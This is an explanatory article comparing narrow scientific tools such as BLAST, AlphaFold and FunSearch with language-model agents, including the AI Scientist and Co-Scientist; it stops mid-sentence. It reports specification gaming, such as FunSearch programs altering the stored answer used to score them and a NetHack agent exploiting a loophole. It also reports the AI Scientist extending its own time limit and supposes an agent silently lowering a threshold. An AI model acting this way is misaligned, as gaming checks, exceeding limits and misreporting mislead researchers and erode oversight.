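# General-purpose language model agents in place of narrow tools in science

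## Narrow scientific tools and language model agents

Scientists have long used computers for particular analyses, such as comparing two genes or predicting the shape of a protein. A narrow tool is a program that performs only one kind of analysis, with a fixed kind of input and output. Since about 2023, research groups have also built agents around language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An agent can choose which analysis to run, write the code for it, read the result and then choose what to do next.

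Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, write that before large language models arrived, AI could help science only with specific tasks, such as discovering new materials and predicting protein shapes. Their system, the AI Scientist, proposes an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. An agent can also run a narrow tool as one step of its work, as a researcher would.

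### Comparing genomes

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, which a computer stores as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, standing for the four chemical bases. Proteins can also be written as strings, with a letter for each of twenty amino acids. When biologists sequence a new gene, its resemblance to a known gene or protein often gives the first clue to what it does, as Altschul, Gish and colleagues noted in *Basic Local Alignment Search Tool* (1990).

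Genes that descend from a common ancestor become less alike as mutations replace, delete or insert letters in their sequences. To measure how similar two of them still are, a program builds a sequence alignment. It writes one sequence above the other, inserts gaps so that corresponding letters share a column, and adds up a score over the columns.

Take ACGT and AGT, with +1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and −2 for a gap. AGT is one letter short, so it needs at least one gap, and a single gap can go in four places:

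| AGT with one gap | Columns against ACGT | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A-GT | +1, −2, +1, +1 | 1 |
| AG-T | +1, −1, −2, +1 | −1 |
| -AGT | −2, −1, +1, +1 | −1 |
| AGT- | +1, −1, −1, −2 | −3 |

The best alignment has three matches and one gap, for a score of 3 − 2 = 1. A biologist would take the gap to mean that one lineage lost a C or the other gained one.

Listing every placement of the gaps becomes hopeless for longer sequences. The exact method, dynamic programming, builds the answer up from shorter pieces. Let F(i, j) be the best score for the first i letters of one sequence against the first j letters of the other. The last column of that alignment either pairs the two final letters or sets one of them against a gap, so

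F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + s, F(i−1, j) − 2, F(i, j−1) − 2 },

where s is +1 if the two final letters match and −1 if they differ. The program starts from F(0, 0) = 0 and fills in a table cell by cell. For the example, the last cell, F(4, 3), comes out at 1, in agreement with the hand count.

The method guarantees the best score under the chosen rules, but the number of cells grows as the product of the two sequences' lengths. The toy example needs 12 cells, while a query of 1,000 letters against a database of 10 billion letters needs 10 trillion. In 1990, Altschul and colleagues called the approach impractical for large databases without a supercomputer or special hardware, and databases have grown a great deal since.

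### BLAST

Altschul and colleagues wrote BLAST to reduce the computation needed to compare sequences, and it became the standard tool for the task. It searches for local similarity, meaning stretches of two sequences that resemble each other even if the rest does not. This suits proteins, which tend to consist of modules that appear in different combinations.

BLAST saves time by skipping most of the table. It first cuts the query into overlapping "words" of a fixed length w, so a query of n letters gives n − w + 1 words. With w = 2, ACGT gives AC, CG and GT. BLAST then scans the database for these words and extends each match in both directions until the score drops. The database sequence AGT contains GT. Extending this match to the left would pair C with A and lower the score, so the search stops at GT, with a score of 2, and misses the matching A at the front. With w = 3, the words are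 ACG and CGT, neither of which occurs in AGT, so the search finds nothing.

This shortcut makes BLAST miss some matches. For proteins, BLAST also accepts near matches to a word that score above a threshold. Altschul and colleagues estimated that, at one setting, it would miss about a fifth of the matches with a score of 55, roughly the level at which a match becomes distinguishable from chance, and about a tenth of those near 70. But it ran about ten times faster than existing tools of comparable sensitivity.

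The 1990 program did not allow gaps, so it could not have produced the alignment worked out above. A version that allowed gaps followed in 1997, according to *The BLAST Sequence Analysis Tool* (2013), a handbook chapter from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which maintains the program. Current versions use the better gap-free matches as starting points for a gapped extension. At first they record only the extension's score and extent. A final phase, the traceback, locates the insertions and deletions, only for the remaining candidates.

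BLAST takes a query sequence, a database and search settings, and returns a list of alignments. Each entry gives the identifiers of the two sequences, the alignment's start and end positions, the gaps, the score and an "expect value", or E-value. The user can get the list as a readable report, a plain table or a structured format such as XML, whose syntax another program can check automatically. The public website limits queries to 1,000,000 letters for DNA and 100,000 for protein, according to the National Library of Medicine's *How BLAST Works*.

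The E-value is the number of matches at least this good that a search would turn up by chance if the query and the database were random strings. Leaving aside a correction for the ends of sequences, BLAST computes it as

E = K n L e^(−λs),

where n is the length of the query, L the total length of the database, s the score, and K and λ constants that depend on the scoring rules. Doubling the database doubles E, while a higher score shrinks it exponentially. An E-value of 0.001 means that about one random search in a thousand would produce a match this good.

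BLAST's E-values can be wrong. *A BLAST from the past* (Lu, Noble and Keich, 2024) reports tests of the protein version of BLAST on randomly generated queries, in which the E-values were generally reasonable but sometimes too high or too low. In one case, more than 10% of random alignments received an E-value of 0.05 or less, over twice the share that value implies. Such an error can lead a biologist to pursue a false relationship, but it is confined to one known column of the output, and other researchers can test for it, as this study did. The biologist does the rest of the work, choosing the sequence and the database and deciding what a match means.

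### AlphaFold

A narrow tool can also be a large neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings that it adjusts during training on examples. AlphaFold, from the company Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes in the protein's amino acid sequence and an alignment of related sequences, and returns coordinates for all the protein's atoms except the hydrogens, with a confidence score for each amino acid. Google DeepMind trained it largely on structures that laboratories had already determined by experiment. In 2020 it entered CASP, a blind contest in which the organisers hold back newly solved structures and compare them with the entrants' predictions. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone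 was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. Two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions. AlphaFold is still as narrow as BLAST, because it returns only coordinates and confidence scores, whatever sequence a user submits.

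*Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the AlphaFold team no longer existed and that Google was concentrating on Gemini, its family of general-purpose models. The headline overstates the loss to users. The database and the prediction server remain available, and many of the staff had left the team more than a year earlier, according to a company spokesperson cited by Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

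### Language models and the agent loop

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, which may be a word or part of one, based on everything written so far. After "DNA is written in four", for example, the fragment "letters" is far more probable than "wheels". Ordinary software picks a fragment, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Training on an enormous body of text makes the continuations useful, and since that text includes computer code, the model can also write programs and the commands that start other programs. Unlike AlphaFold, whose output can only describe a shape, a language model can output anything that people write down, including instructions to a machine.

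A language model alone produces only text, so it cannot open a file or start BLAST. It needs a harness, ordinary software that passes it text, runs its code and stops it. To use a program, the model writes a tool call, a passage in an agreed format that names the program and its inputs. The harness recognises the format, runs the program and adds the output to the model's next input. In the AI Scientist, for example, Lu and colleagues connected the language model to the web and to Semantic Scholar, a search service for research papers, so that the system could discard ideas too close to existing work.

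The programs that developers connect to a language model determine what its tool calls can do. Some programs do one thing, like search the literature. Others, like a command line, run any code the model writes, so developers often run that code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the code can access. A sandbox might contain one folder of data and have no internet connection.

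An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Suppose a researcher has a file containing DNA from an unknown bacterium and asks an agent to identify the species. The agent's sandbox holds the file, a copy of BLAST and some databases. The task might run as follows.

1. The harness puts together a text that contains the developers' standing instructions, a description of the one available tool (a command line inside the sandbox) and the researcher's question. It passes this text to the model.
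2. The model writes a tool call that asks for the contents of the file. The harness runs the command and appends the result, a sequence of some 1,400 letters.
3. The model writes a call that runs BLAST on the sequence against a database called "bacteria". The sandbox has no database of that name, and BLAST returns an error message, which the harness appends like any other result.
4. With the error now part of its text, the model writes a call that lists the databases. One of them covers a gene that biologists commonly use to identify bacteria.
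5. The model repeats the search with the right name and asks for the output as a table. The first two rows give different species with almost the same score.
6. The model writes a few lines of code to count the positions at which the unknown sequence differs from each candidate. The harness runs the code, and the first candidate turns out to be closer.
7. The model writes an answer that names the first species and mentions the runner-up. This text contains no tool call, so the harness ends the loop and shows the answer to the researcher.

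BLAST did the same work here that it does for a human user. The agent picked the database, repaired the failed command and judged a close result, all of which the biologist used to do. Nobody told it to list the databases or to write the extra code in step 6. It could have stopped at step 5 and confidently reported the top row, and the researcher would have received an equally neat sentence. Software can confirm that a BLAST report in XML has the right form, but it can check much less in a paragraph of free text.

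What an agent does depends as much on its surroundings as on the model. In the example, no command inside the sandbox can reach NCBI's public website, but with an internet connection the agent could have sent its search there instead. NCBI warns that people who submit many hundreds or thousands of searches to the website in a short time may break its usage guidelines, and a loop can submit searches for as long as the harness keeps it running. Developers therefore commonly limit the number of rounds or the running time.

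An agent is aligned if its choices match what its users and developers intend. Developers train language models to be aligned and test whether they are, but no known method guarantees it.

People often call scientific analysis tools such as BLAST and AlphaFold safe even though the alignment problem remains unsolved. Language model agents now do much of the same work, and it is an open question whether they are safe too.

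## What separates a tool from an agent

Researchers do not agree on what makes a program an agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions that computer scientists have proposed since 1995. The oldest, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A much stricter definition from 2023 requires the system to keep taking actions that serve a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, lists further attributes, such as memory of earlier interactions.

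Most of these definitions combine several properties, and a system can have some without the others. Two people may then agree on every fact about a program and still disagree on whether it is an agent. Looking at the properties one at a time is more useful.

### Four properties

Four properties account for most of the difference between BLAST and an agent that uses BLAST to identify a bacterium.

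A system's range of tasks is the set of requests it accepts. BLAST accepts only sequence searches, while a language model accepts any request a person can put into words, although it may carry out the request badly.

A system's action space is everything it is technically able to do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Identifying a bacterium never requires deleting the researcher's data file, but an agent with a command line in a sandbox can delete it unless the developers have write-protected it. The documentation usually gives the range of tasks, but the action space depends on which programs, files and networks the system can reach, and the developers may not have a full list of these.

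Systems also differ in who or what chooses the next step. BLAST's programmers chose its steps in advance. Some steps, such as how far to extend a match, depend on the data, but a person wrote the rule and can work out what it will do. In an agent, the language model chooses the next step. After the failed search in the bacterium example, the model could also have guessed another database name or given up, and no rule in the code determined which it would do.

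BLAST stops at the end of the database, while an agent stops when the model gives its answer or the run reaches the developers' limit. Some systems choose every step but not when to stop, because someone else has fixed the length of the run.

### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sorts AI systems by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). All three come in degrees, and he argues that developers should not combine high levels of all three. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives examples of systems that are strong in only one. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is very good at the board game Go. Aguirre describes a self-driving car as autonomous but narrow.

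Generality corresponds closely to the range of tasks. Autonomy covers both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop. Intelligence has no counterpart among the four properties, which describe how people set up a system, not how well it works. This gap matters because a stronger model in the same harness will find more ways to use the same action space.

Aguirre's scheme does not treat the action space separately. Suppose a laboratory has a language model that answers questions about genomes, and then gives it permission to change files on the laboratory's server. The model is no more general or intelligent than before, and it may ask for approval just as often, but its mistakes can now destroy data.

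Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define efficacy as a system's ability to perceive its environment and have an effect on it. They rate it by combining how much the system can change with where it acts. A system that can only observe rates 0 in any environment. One with a limited set of actions rates 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts on physical objects directly. Efficacy is a judgement about likely impact, whereas the action space is the list of actions a system can take. Both change when a developer connects a new tool.

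Their other properties are autonomy, generality and goal complexity, which is higher when a goal breaks down into many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. They rated four systems from 0 to 5 on each:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
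| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the language models in the table are several generations old. Still, the ratings show that the properties are only loosely related. The car is rated highest for autonomy and efficacy but is less general than a chat model from 2022. AlphaGo is rated as autonomous as Claude with tools, although it can only play Go.

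### Five hard examples

BLAST is the simplest of five systems that test the four properties. The next is a neural network that controls a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs that solve mathematical problems. The physicist Mario Krenn's search program designs experiments in quantum optics, the study of light at the level of single particles. The last is a chat model whose harness lets it call BLAST once per question. The table also includes the agent that identifies a bacterium, for comparison.

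| System | Tasks accepted | Action space | Who chooses the next step | Who decides when to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAST | Sequence search | Reading a database, writing a report | The programmers, in advance | The programmers, in advance | Narrow tool |
| Tokamak controller | Holding a plasma to set targets | Voltages on magnetic coils | The network, 10,000 times a second | The operators | Narrow tool that chooses its own steps |
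| FunSearch | One mathematical problem at a time | Whatever its programs can reach when they run | The developers fix the loop, and the model writes each program | The researchers | Narrow tool with a wide action space |
| Krenn's search program | Finding optical set-ups with a chosen property | Arrangements of parts in a simulator | Written rules and random draws | Krenn | Narrow tool with unforeseen results |
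| Chat model with one BLAST call | Any written request | Text and one database search | The model, for that one search | The harness | General, but not an agent |
| Agent with a command line | Any written request | Any command the sandbox permits | The model | The model, within set limits | Agent |

BLAST is a narrow tool by every criterion. Like several of the other systems, it searches for the highest score it can find, but it can vary only how two sequences line up and cannot raise a score by changing the database.

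### The tokamak controller

A tokamak uses magnetic fields from coils around a vessel to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so a control system has to adjust the currents in the coils continuously. Engineers usually calculate these currents beforehand and then design separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. They have to redo much of this work for a new plasma shape.

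In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced the separate controllers on a tokamak in Lausanne with a single neural network that sets the voltages of all 19 control coils. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Researchers in that field call any such program an "agent", whether or not it uses a language model. The reward at each moment depended on how well the plasma met targets for properties such as position, current and outline.

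The network trained in a simulator. If it crossed a specified limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the simulated run ended with a penalty, and over time it learned to stay within the limits. The team then ran it on the real machine without further training. In each experiment, a conventional controller forms the plasma and hands over at a preset time. The network then sends new voltages 10,000 times a second. In one demonstration, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. In another, the outline of the plasma was off target by 0.75 cm on average, where the researchers had considered 2 cm acceptable.

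The network chooses its next step by itself, while people choose the task, the starting time and the length of the run. The task is extremely narrow. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, retells what happened with the first controller that kept a plasma stable. Its source is a 2023 interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders.

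The plasma held for two seconds, amazing the Lausanne physicists, who had thought it impossible. The network was using coils that engineers had installed for a different purpose. This kept the plasma stable but put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. A human engineer would have known not to try it. The physicists agreed that the network had found a new control strategy, but asked the team never to use it again because they were afraid something would break. The team removed those coils from the network's action space and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

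The reward did not account for mechanical strain, so the network was not trained to avoid it. Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying the reward as loosely as possible so that the learning algorithm can find its own solution. The loose reward led to both the stable plasma and the strain. The limits on coil current worked because someone had specified them, but it is easy to leave out a limit that every engineer takes for granted.

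Aguirre writes that narrow AI has predictable scope and behaviour, though its results can be unpredictable. His example is a chess program, which may make moves that no human could foresee but will only play chess. He could say the same of the tokamak controller, which only ever set coil voltages. His claim would still hold, but a surprising pattern of voltages can damage the machine, while a surprising chess move can at worst lose a game. The harm an unpredictable result can do depends on the system's action space, and it can be large even when the task is narrow.

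### FunSearch and specification gaming

FunSearch works on one mathematical problem at a time. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick from a grid in many dimensions without any three lying on a line. On a three-by-three grid, the four points of a two-by-two square in one corner contain no such line, but adding any of the other five points completes one. An early choice can therefore rule out many later ones, and in higher dimensions there are far too many combinations to try all of them.

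In FunSearch, a language model writes a short program that gives every point a priority. Ordinary software uses the priorities to build a set of points, checks that the set contains no line and scores it. The model then writes variations on the more successful programs, and the cycle repeats. The model never chooses the problem, changes the order of the steps or decides when to stop.

According to the FunSearch researchers, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, the search led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound for the cap set problem. The researchers contributed to this result by reading the programs, noticing that one of the best treated certain groups of points alike, and restricting the search to sets with the same symmetry. The restricted search soon found much larger sets.

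Alex Novikov, a member of the team, also told Dharna and colleagues about programs that earned high scores without solving the problem. Some returned outputs that the scoring software handled wrongly. In one case the software compared each program's output with a stored correct answer, and FunSearch produced a program that changed the stored answer to make it easier to match.

Specification gaming means meeting the literal measure of success without doing what the people who chose it wanted. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers trained a program to maximise its points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without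 finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

By this definition the tokamak is a borderline case. The controller kept the plasma stable, which is what the reward was meant to measure, but it broke a condition that the reward left out. Tampering with a stored answer is a much clearer example, because it raises the score without improving the mathematics.

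FunSearch's task was about as narrow as BLAST's, but its action space was far wider. Its programs were supposed only to return an answer. But because the model wrote them in a general-purpose programming language, they could do whatever their environment permitted, which here included changing the data used to score them. Aguirre could fairly reply that FunSearch contains a general language model and so is not narrow AI in his sense. That reply defends his definition, but not the more common assumption that a system with a single job will do only that job.

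A good record on a narrow task also doesn't guarantee that a program is doing what was intended. Dharna and colleagues describe a test in the computer game NetHack that requires a program to go deep into a dungeon and find a character called the Oracle. One program, trained with a reward derived from a language model's judgement of progress in the game, passed in 40 percent of attempts, an unprecedented rate. But it was staying on the first level and eating a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then sometimes looked like the Oracle, and the test counted them as the real one. Earlier programs hadn't found this loophole in the same test. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more thoroughly.

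These examples don't show how often such things happen, because Novikov gave no figures and Dharna and colleagues picked their anecdotes for being surprising. The tampering doesn't cast doubt on the cap set result, since anyone can check that no three of the listed points lie on a line. But one well-documented case is enough to refute a guarantee, and the tokamak and FunSearch are two such cases.

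### Krenn's search program

In other cases researchers run a program because they hope it will surprise them. In 2014, Krenn was a doctoral student looking for experiments that would produce complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. Physicists had mostly designed such experiments by intuition. Krenn wrote a program, later named Melvin, that contained a mathematical description of the optical parts in his laboratory, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals. It combined parts at random in a simulator, calculated the resulting quantum state and reported any state with the kind of entanglement he wanted. It also added useful arrangements to its stock of parts so later attempts could build on them.

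One of Krenn's searches used two crystals that can each emit a pair of photons. In Krenn's colour analogy, the photons in a three-dimensional entangled pair are both red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 joint possibilities, so he thought nine dimensions was the maximum. When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with ten.

Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to understand the program's design. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the design, either the first crystal produces all four photons or the second one does, and the two possibilities exist in a quantum superposition. The photons' origin was therefore another property that could vary, which Krenn had left out of his count. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in a famous experiment in the early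 1990s, but Krenn had not known about it, and he says nobody had connected the technique with entanglement before.

Krenn and his colleagues then extended the idea by hand. They counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked these numbers up in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found them under graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. Physicists can now answer questions about such experiments by translating them into questions about graphs. Several laboratories have since observed effects that the theory predicted.

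The program broke no rule by exceeding nine dimensions. Krenn has described nine as a limit he imposed, but it was only the most he expected. If he had programmed it to reject anything higher as an error, he would have thrown away the discovery. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015), which introduced Melvin, presents unfamiliar techniques as a strength of the method. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a later review, adds that scientists can often interpret the designs such a search finds, and can learn new concepts from them.

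This program fits Aguirre's description of narrow AI well. Its results were unpredictable, but it only arranged virtual parts. At worst, it could have proposed an experiment that does not work, perhaps because of a simulator bug, and a physicist would have had to study the design before anyone built it. The tokamak controller's idea was equally original, but the controller applied it directly to the coils without that review.

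### A chat model that calls BLAST once

A chat model can handle a wide range of tasks but is narrow in almost every other way. Suppose a user pastes in a DNA sequence and asks what it is. The model runs one BLAST search and explains the result in a paragraph. The same model could also translate a poem, but its only actions are writing text and searching one kind of database, and the harness allows only one tool call.

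*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but it does count a system that takes a research question and then searches for, filters and summarises papers by itself. The chat model with BLAST falls between the two because it chooses whether to search and with which settings, but cannot take a further step based on the result. If the search returns an error, or two species with nearly equal scores, the model can only report this or gloss over it. A careless answer may still mislead the user, but it does no other harm until somebody relies on it.

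A developer can turn this system into an agent without changing the language model. If the harness allows any number of calls, the model chooses each step and when to stop. If the developer also replaces the BLAST connection with a command line, the model can run any program on the machine instead of only one kind of search. The chat window may look the same to the user after both changes.

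## How general agents take over work from narrow tools

An agent can take over the work of a narrow tool in three ways. It can call the tool, replacing the person or the pipeline (a script that runs several programs in a fixed order) that used to run it. An agent that calls BLAST, for example, still depends on BLAST. The agent can also write new code that does the same job. This code can replace the old tool, although it often relies on the same published software. Finally, the language model can answer without running any analysis.

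### Calling a tool, writing code and answering alone

Google's Science Skills lets an agent use more than 30 existing life-science databases and tools, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). They include the protein catalogue UniProt, the AlphaFold Database, and AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind network that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. The agent can also draw protein structures and save scripts that repeat the analysis, according to Google's *Gemini for Science*.

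In Google's internal tests, an agent took minutes to do an analysis of protein structures that normally takes hours. The agent looked up the same AlphaFold predictions a researcher would, so most of the time saved presumably came from automating the manual work between the tools, such as finding the right entries, converting files and drawing figures.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) describes ERA, another Google system, which writes new code. A researcher supplies a problem and a way to score solutions, and ERA tries thousands of programs in a loop like FunSearch's. Tech Times reports that ERA produced 40 methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-written methods on a public leaderboard. It also wrote 14 programs for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions that beat the combined forecast of the US Centers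 for Disease Control and Prevention.

ERA has taken over the work of the programmer who used to write narrow tools. A laboratory could replace its old program with one of ERA's, but the new program is also a narrow tool and runs without a language model.

Without tools, a model can answer a question only if its training text covers it. If a user asks which genes the food-poisoning strain *E. coli* O157:H7 has that the harmless laboratory strain K-12 lacks, the model can name the Shiga toxin genes, because many published papers discuss them. Its training text contains nothing about a strain that a hospital sequenced yesterday. The model may still produce a plausible list of genes for that strain, and the user would have no search results to check it against.

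### Finding the genes that one strain has and another lacks

Suppose a hospital laboratory has two newly sequenced strains of the same bacterium, and strain A survives a disinfectant that kills strain B. The genes that A has and B lacks might explain why. Researchers commonly look for these genes with a short script that takes a list of each strain's proteins and compares the two lists using BLAST.

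1. The script turns B's list into a database that BLAST can search.
2. It searches the database with each of A's proteins and keeps the best match.
3. It counts a gene as present in B if the match covers at least 80 percent of A's protein and at least 70 percent of the aligned letters are identical.
4. It writes the names of all the other genes to a file and stops.

If A has 4,200 genes and the script finds a counterpart for 3,988 of them, it reports the other 212 as missing. Some of these will be mistakes, as four of A's genes illustrate:

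| Gene in A | Best match in B's protein list | Best match in B's DNA | Script's result | Likely truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% identical, full length | The same | Present | Present |
| 2 | 64% identical, 97% of the length | The same | Missing | Present in an altered form |
| 3 | None | 98% identical, full length | Missing | Present, but not on B's list |
| 4 | None | None | Missing | Missing |

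Gene 2 falls just short of the 70 percent threshold. Gene 3 is in B's genome, but the program that compiled B's protein list missed it. The script makes the same mistakes every time, so a careful biologist can learn to expect them and check the doubtful genes by hand.

An agent could start with much less. Suppose it gets a file with A's genome, the address of B's genome in an online archive and the question. It might take these steps, most of which need a shell, the command line through which it starts programs:

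| Agent's step | Permissions it needs | What the script needs for the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Download B's genome | Network access, writing files | Nothing, because the researcher supplies the files |
| Install a gene-finding program | Shell, network access, package installation | Nothing, because the protein lists already exist |
| Run that program on both genomes | Shell, reading and writing files | Nothing |
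| Run the BLAST searches | Shell, reading and writing files | Starting BLAST, reading two lists, writing a database |
| Write and run code that applies the thresholds | Shell, reading and writing files | Nothing further, because the rule is in the script |
| Search B's DNA for the 212 genes that seem to be missing | Shell, reading B's genome | The script has no such step |
| Write a report | Writing files | Writing one file |

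In this example, the search of B's DNA finds 37 of the 212 genes. The agent separately lists another 15 that have changed but are still recognisable, and reports the remaining 160 as missing.

The agent has replaced the script and the biologist who would have checked the doubtful genes. It has not replaced BLAST, which made the comparisons both times. The agent's answer is better than the script's, but in another run the same agent might skip the extra search, or lower the threshold to 50 percent without mentioning this in its report.

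The permissions also allow many actions that these steps don't require, such as deleting A's genome. Network access granted for a download may also allow uploads unless an administrator restricts it. Installing a package usually means running code that strangers wrote. If the laboratory downloaded B's genome and installed the gene finder itself, the agent could do the rest without a network connection or permission to install software. But the harness would still have to send text to the language model, which often runs on another company's computers.

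### The AI Scientist

Machine learning researchers automated parts of their own work before they had capable language models. They wrote programs that searched for a neural network's best settings, or the best arrangement of its parts, among options that a person had laid out. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated scientist, an agent system meant to carry a study from idea to written paper without human steps in between. Unlike those programs, it can rewrite the experiment itself.

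The 2024 version needs a template for each research area, with a small working experiment, plotting code and a paper outline. The experiment might train a small language model on Shakespeare's works, which takes a few minutes.

The system first collects ideas by giving the language model the template and an archive of earlier ideas. The model proposes a new idea with a plan for testing it, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, it can search Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, refining its query each time.

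For the experiments, the system uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits a program's files according to written instructions. Aider plans a list of experiments and edits the template's main file, experiment.py, to carry out the first. The harness runs the file and returns the results. Aider then takes notes in the style of a lab journal, revises the plan and edits the file for the next experiment. This cycle can cover up to five experiments. If an experiment crashes or runs too long, Aider receives the error message and can try to fix the code up to four times.

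Lu and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that each experimental run had a time limit of two hours. One idea involves five experiments with up to five runs each, so it can take at most 25 runs and 50 hours. Since Aider can change any line of the code, the system often added plots and measurements that the template lacked. It also occasionally did things its developers had not expected, such as extending its own time limit.

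Aider then writes the paper section by section from the notes and plots, under instructions to use only real results and citations. The system searches Semantic Scholar for related work in up to 20 more rounds, edits the draft to remove repetition and converts it to a PDF. If the conversion fails, Aider gets the error messages and corrects the file.

Finally, an automated reviewer scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2024 the reviewer was the language model GPT-4o, which wrote five reviews and merged them into one. The scores can go into the archive and influence later ideas. A paper cost less than $15 to produce. Lu and colleagues described the typical result as "medium-quality".

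The AI Scientist calls a narrow tool to search Semantic Scholar, but it writes new code for its experiments and relies on the language model's judgement alone for the ratings and the review. It doesn't make older search programs obsolete, since Aider could write such a search into experiment.py. The developers want to replace the researcher's part in the study more than any particular tool. They also fixed the order of the phases, so the system cannot go back and run another experiment if Aider is writing the paper and the results have a gap.

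### The version without a template

A template limits the system to an experiment that someone has already written. Lu and colleagues also describe a later version that starts from a broad topic and writes all the experimental code itself. In this version, OpenAI's o3 proposes the ideas and criticises the code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and GPT-4o examines the plots as images.

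The system works in four stages. It first gets a basic version of the experiment to run. It then adjusts the settings until training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets. In the third stage, it carries out the main research plan. In the fourth, it runs ablation studies, which remove or change one part of the method at a time to see how much that part matters. The last two stages end when their computing budget runs out.

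Within each stage, the system runs a tree search in which each node is one attempt at the experiment, with its own plan, code, results and plots. The harness runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes or GPT-4o classifies a plot as misleading, the system marks the node as buggy.

The system then selects several nodes to develop in parallel. With a preset probability, it tries to repair a buggy node. Otherwise, it tries to improve a working node that GPT-4o rates highly. At the end of the stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage. In the 2024 version, each experiment builds on the one before, so an early mistake can undermine the later experiments. A tree search can abandon a bad branch and continue with another.

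One run studied shortcuts in neural networks. If every 3 in a set of training images is red, a network can learn to recognise the colour and ignore the shape. The first node created coloured images of handwritten digits to test whether slowing part of the learning would prevent this. Later nodes fixed a crash, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and added photographs of celebrities and birds. The ablation studies then varied details of the method, such as the length of its warm-up.

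Some nodes only repeat an experiment with different random seeds, and others calculate the average and spread of the repeated results. The whole process takes from several hours to more than 15 hours. It no longer uses a template, which was the last part that a person had to write for a specific experiment. The four stages and the rules for ending them are still fixed code.

### Google's co-scientist

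A co-scientist is an agent system that proposes hypotheses or experiments to human researchers, who choose among them. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) introduced Google's system, which ran on Gemini 2.0 and is now called Co-Scientist.

A researcher gives it a goal in ordinary words, such as finding an existing drug that might treat leukaemia. A supervisor agent splits the goal into tasks and divides the computing power among specialised agents that work in parallel, as Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* explains. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) names six of them, all of which use Gemini:

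| Agent | Its job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses |
| Reflection | Criticises them as a peer reviewer would |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in a tournament of simulated debates |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses, which helps to avoid duplicates |
| Evolution | Simplifies or combines the best hypotheses, or writes very different ones |
| Meta-review | Finds recurring faults and passes them to Generation and Reflection |

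The tournament uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. If hypotheses A and B have the ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score against B is

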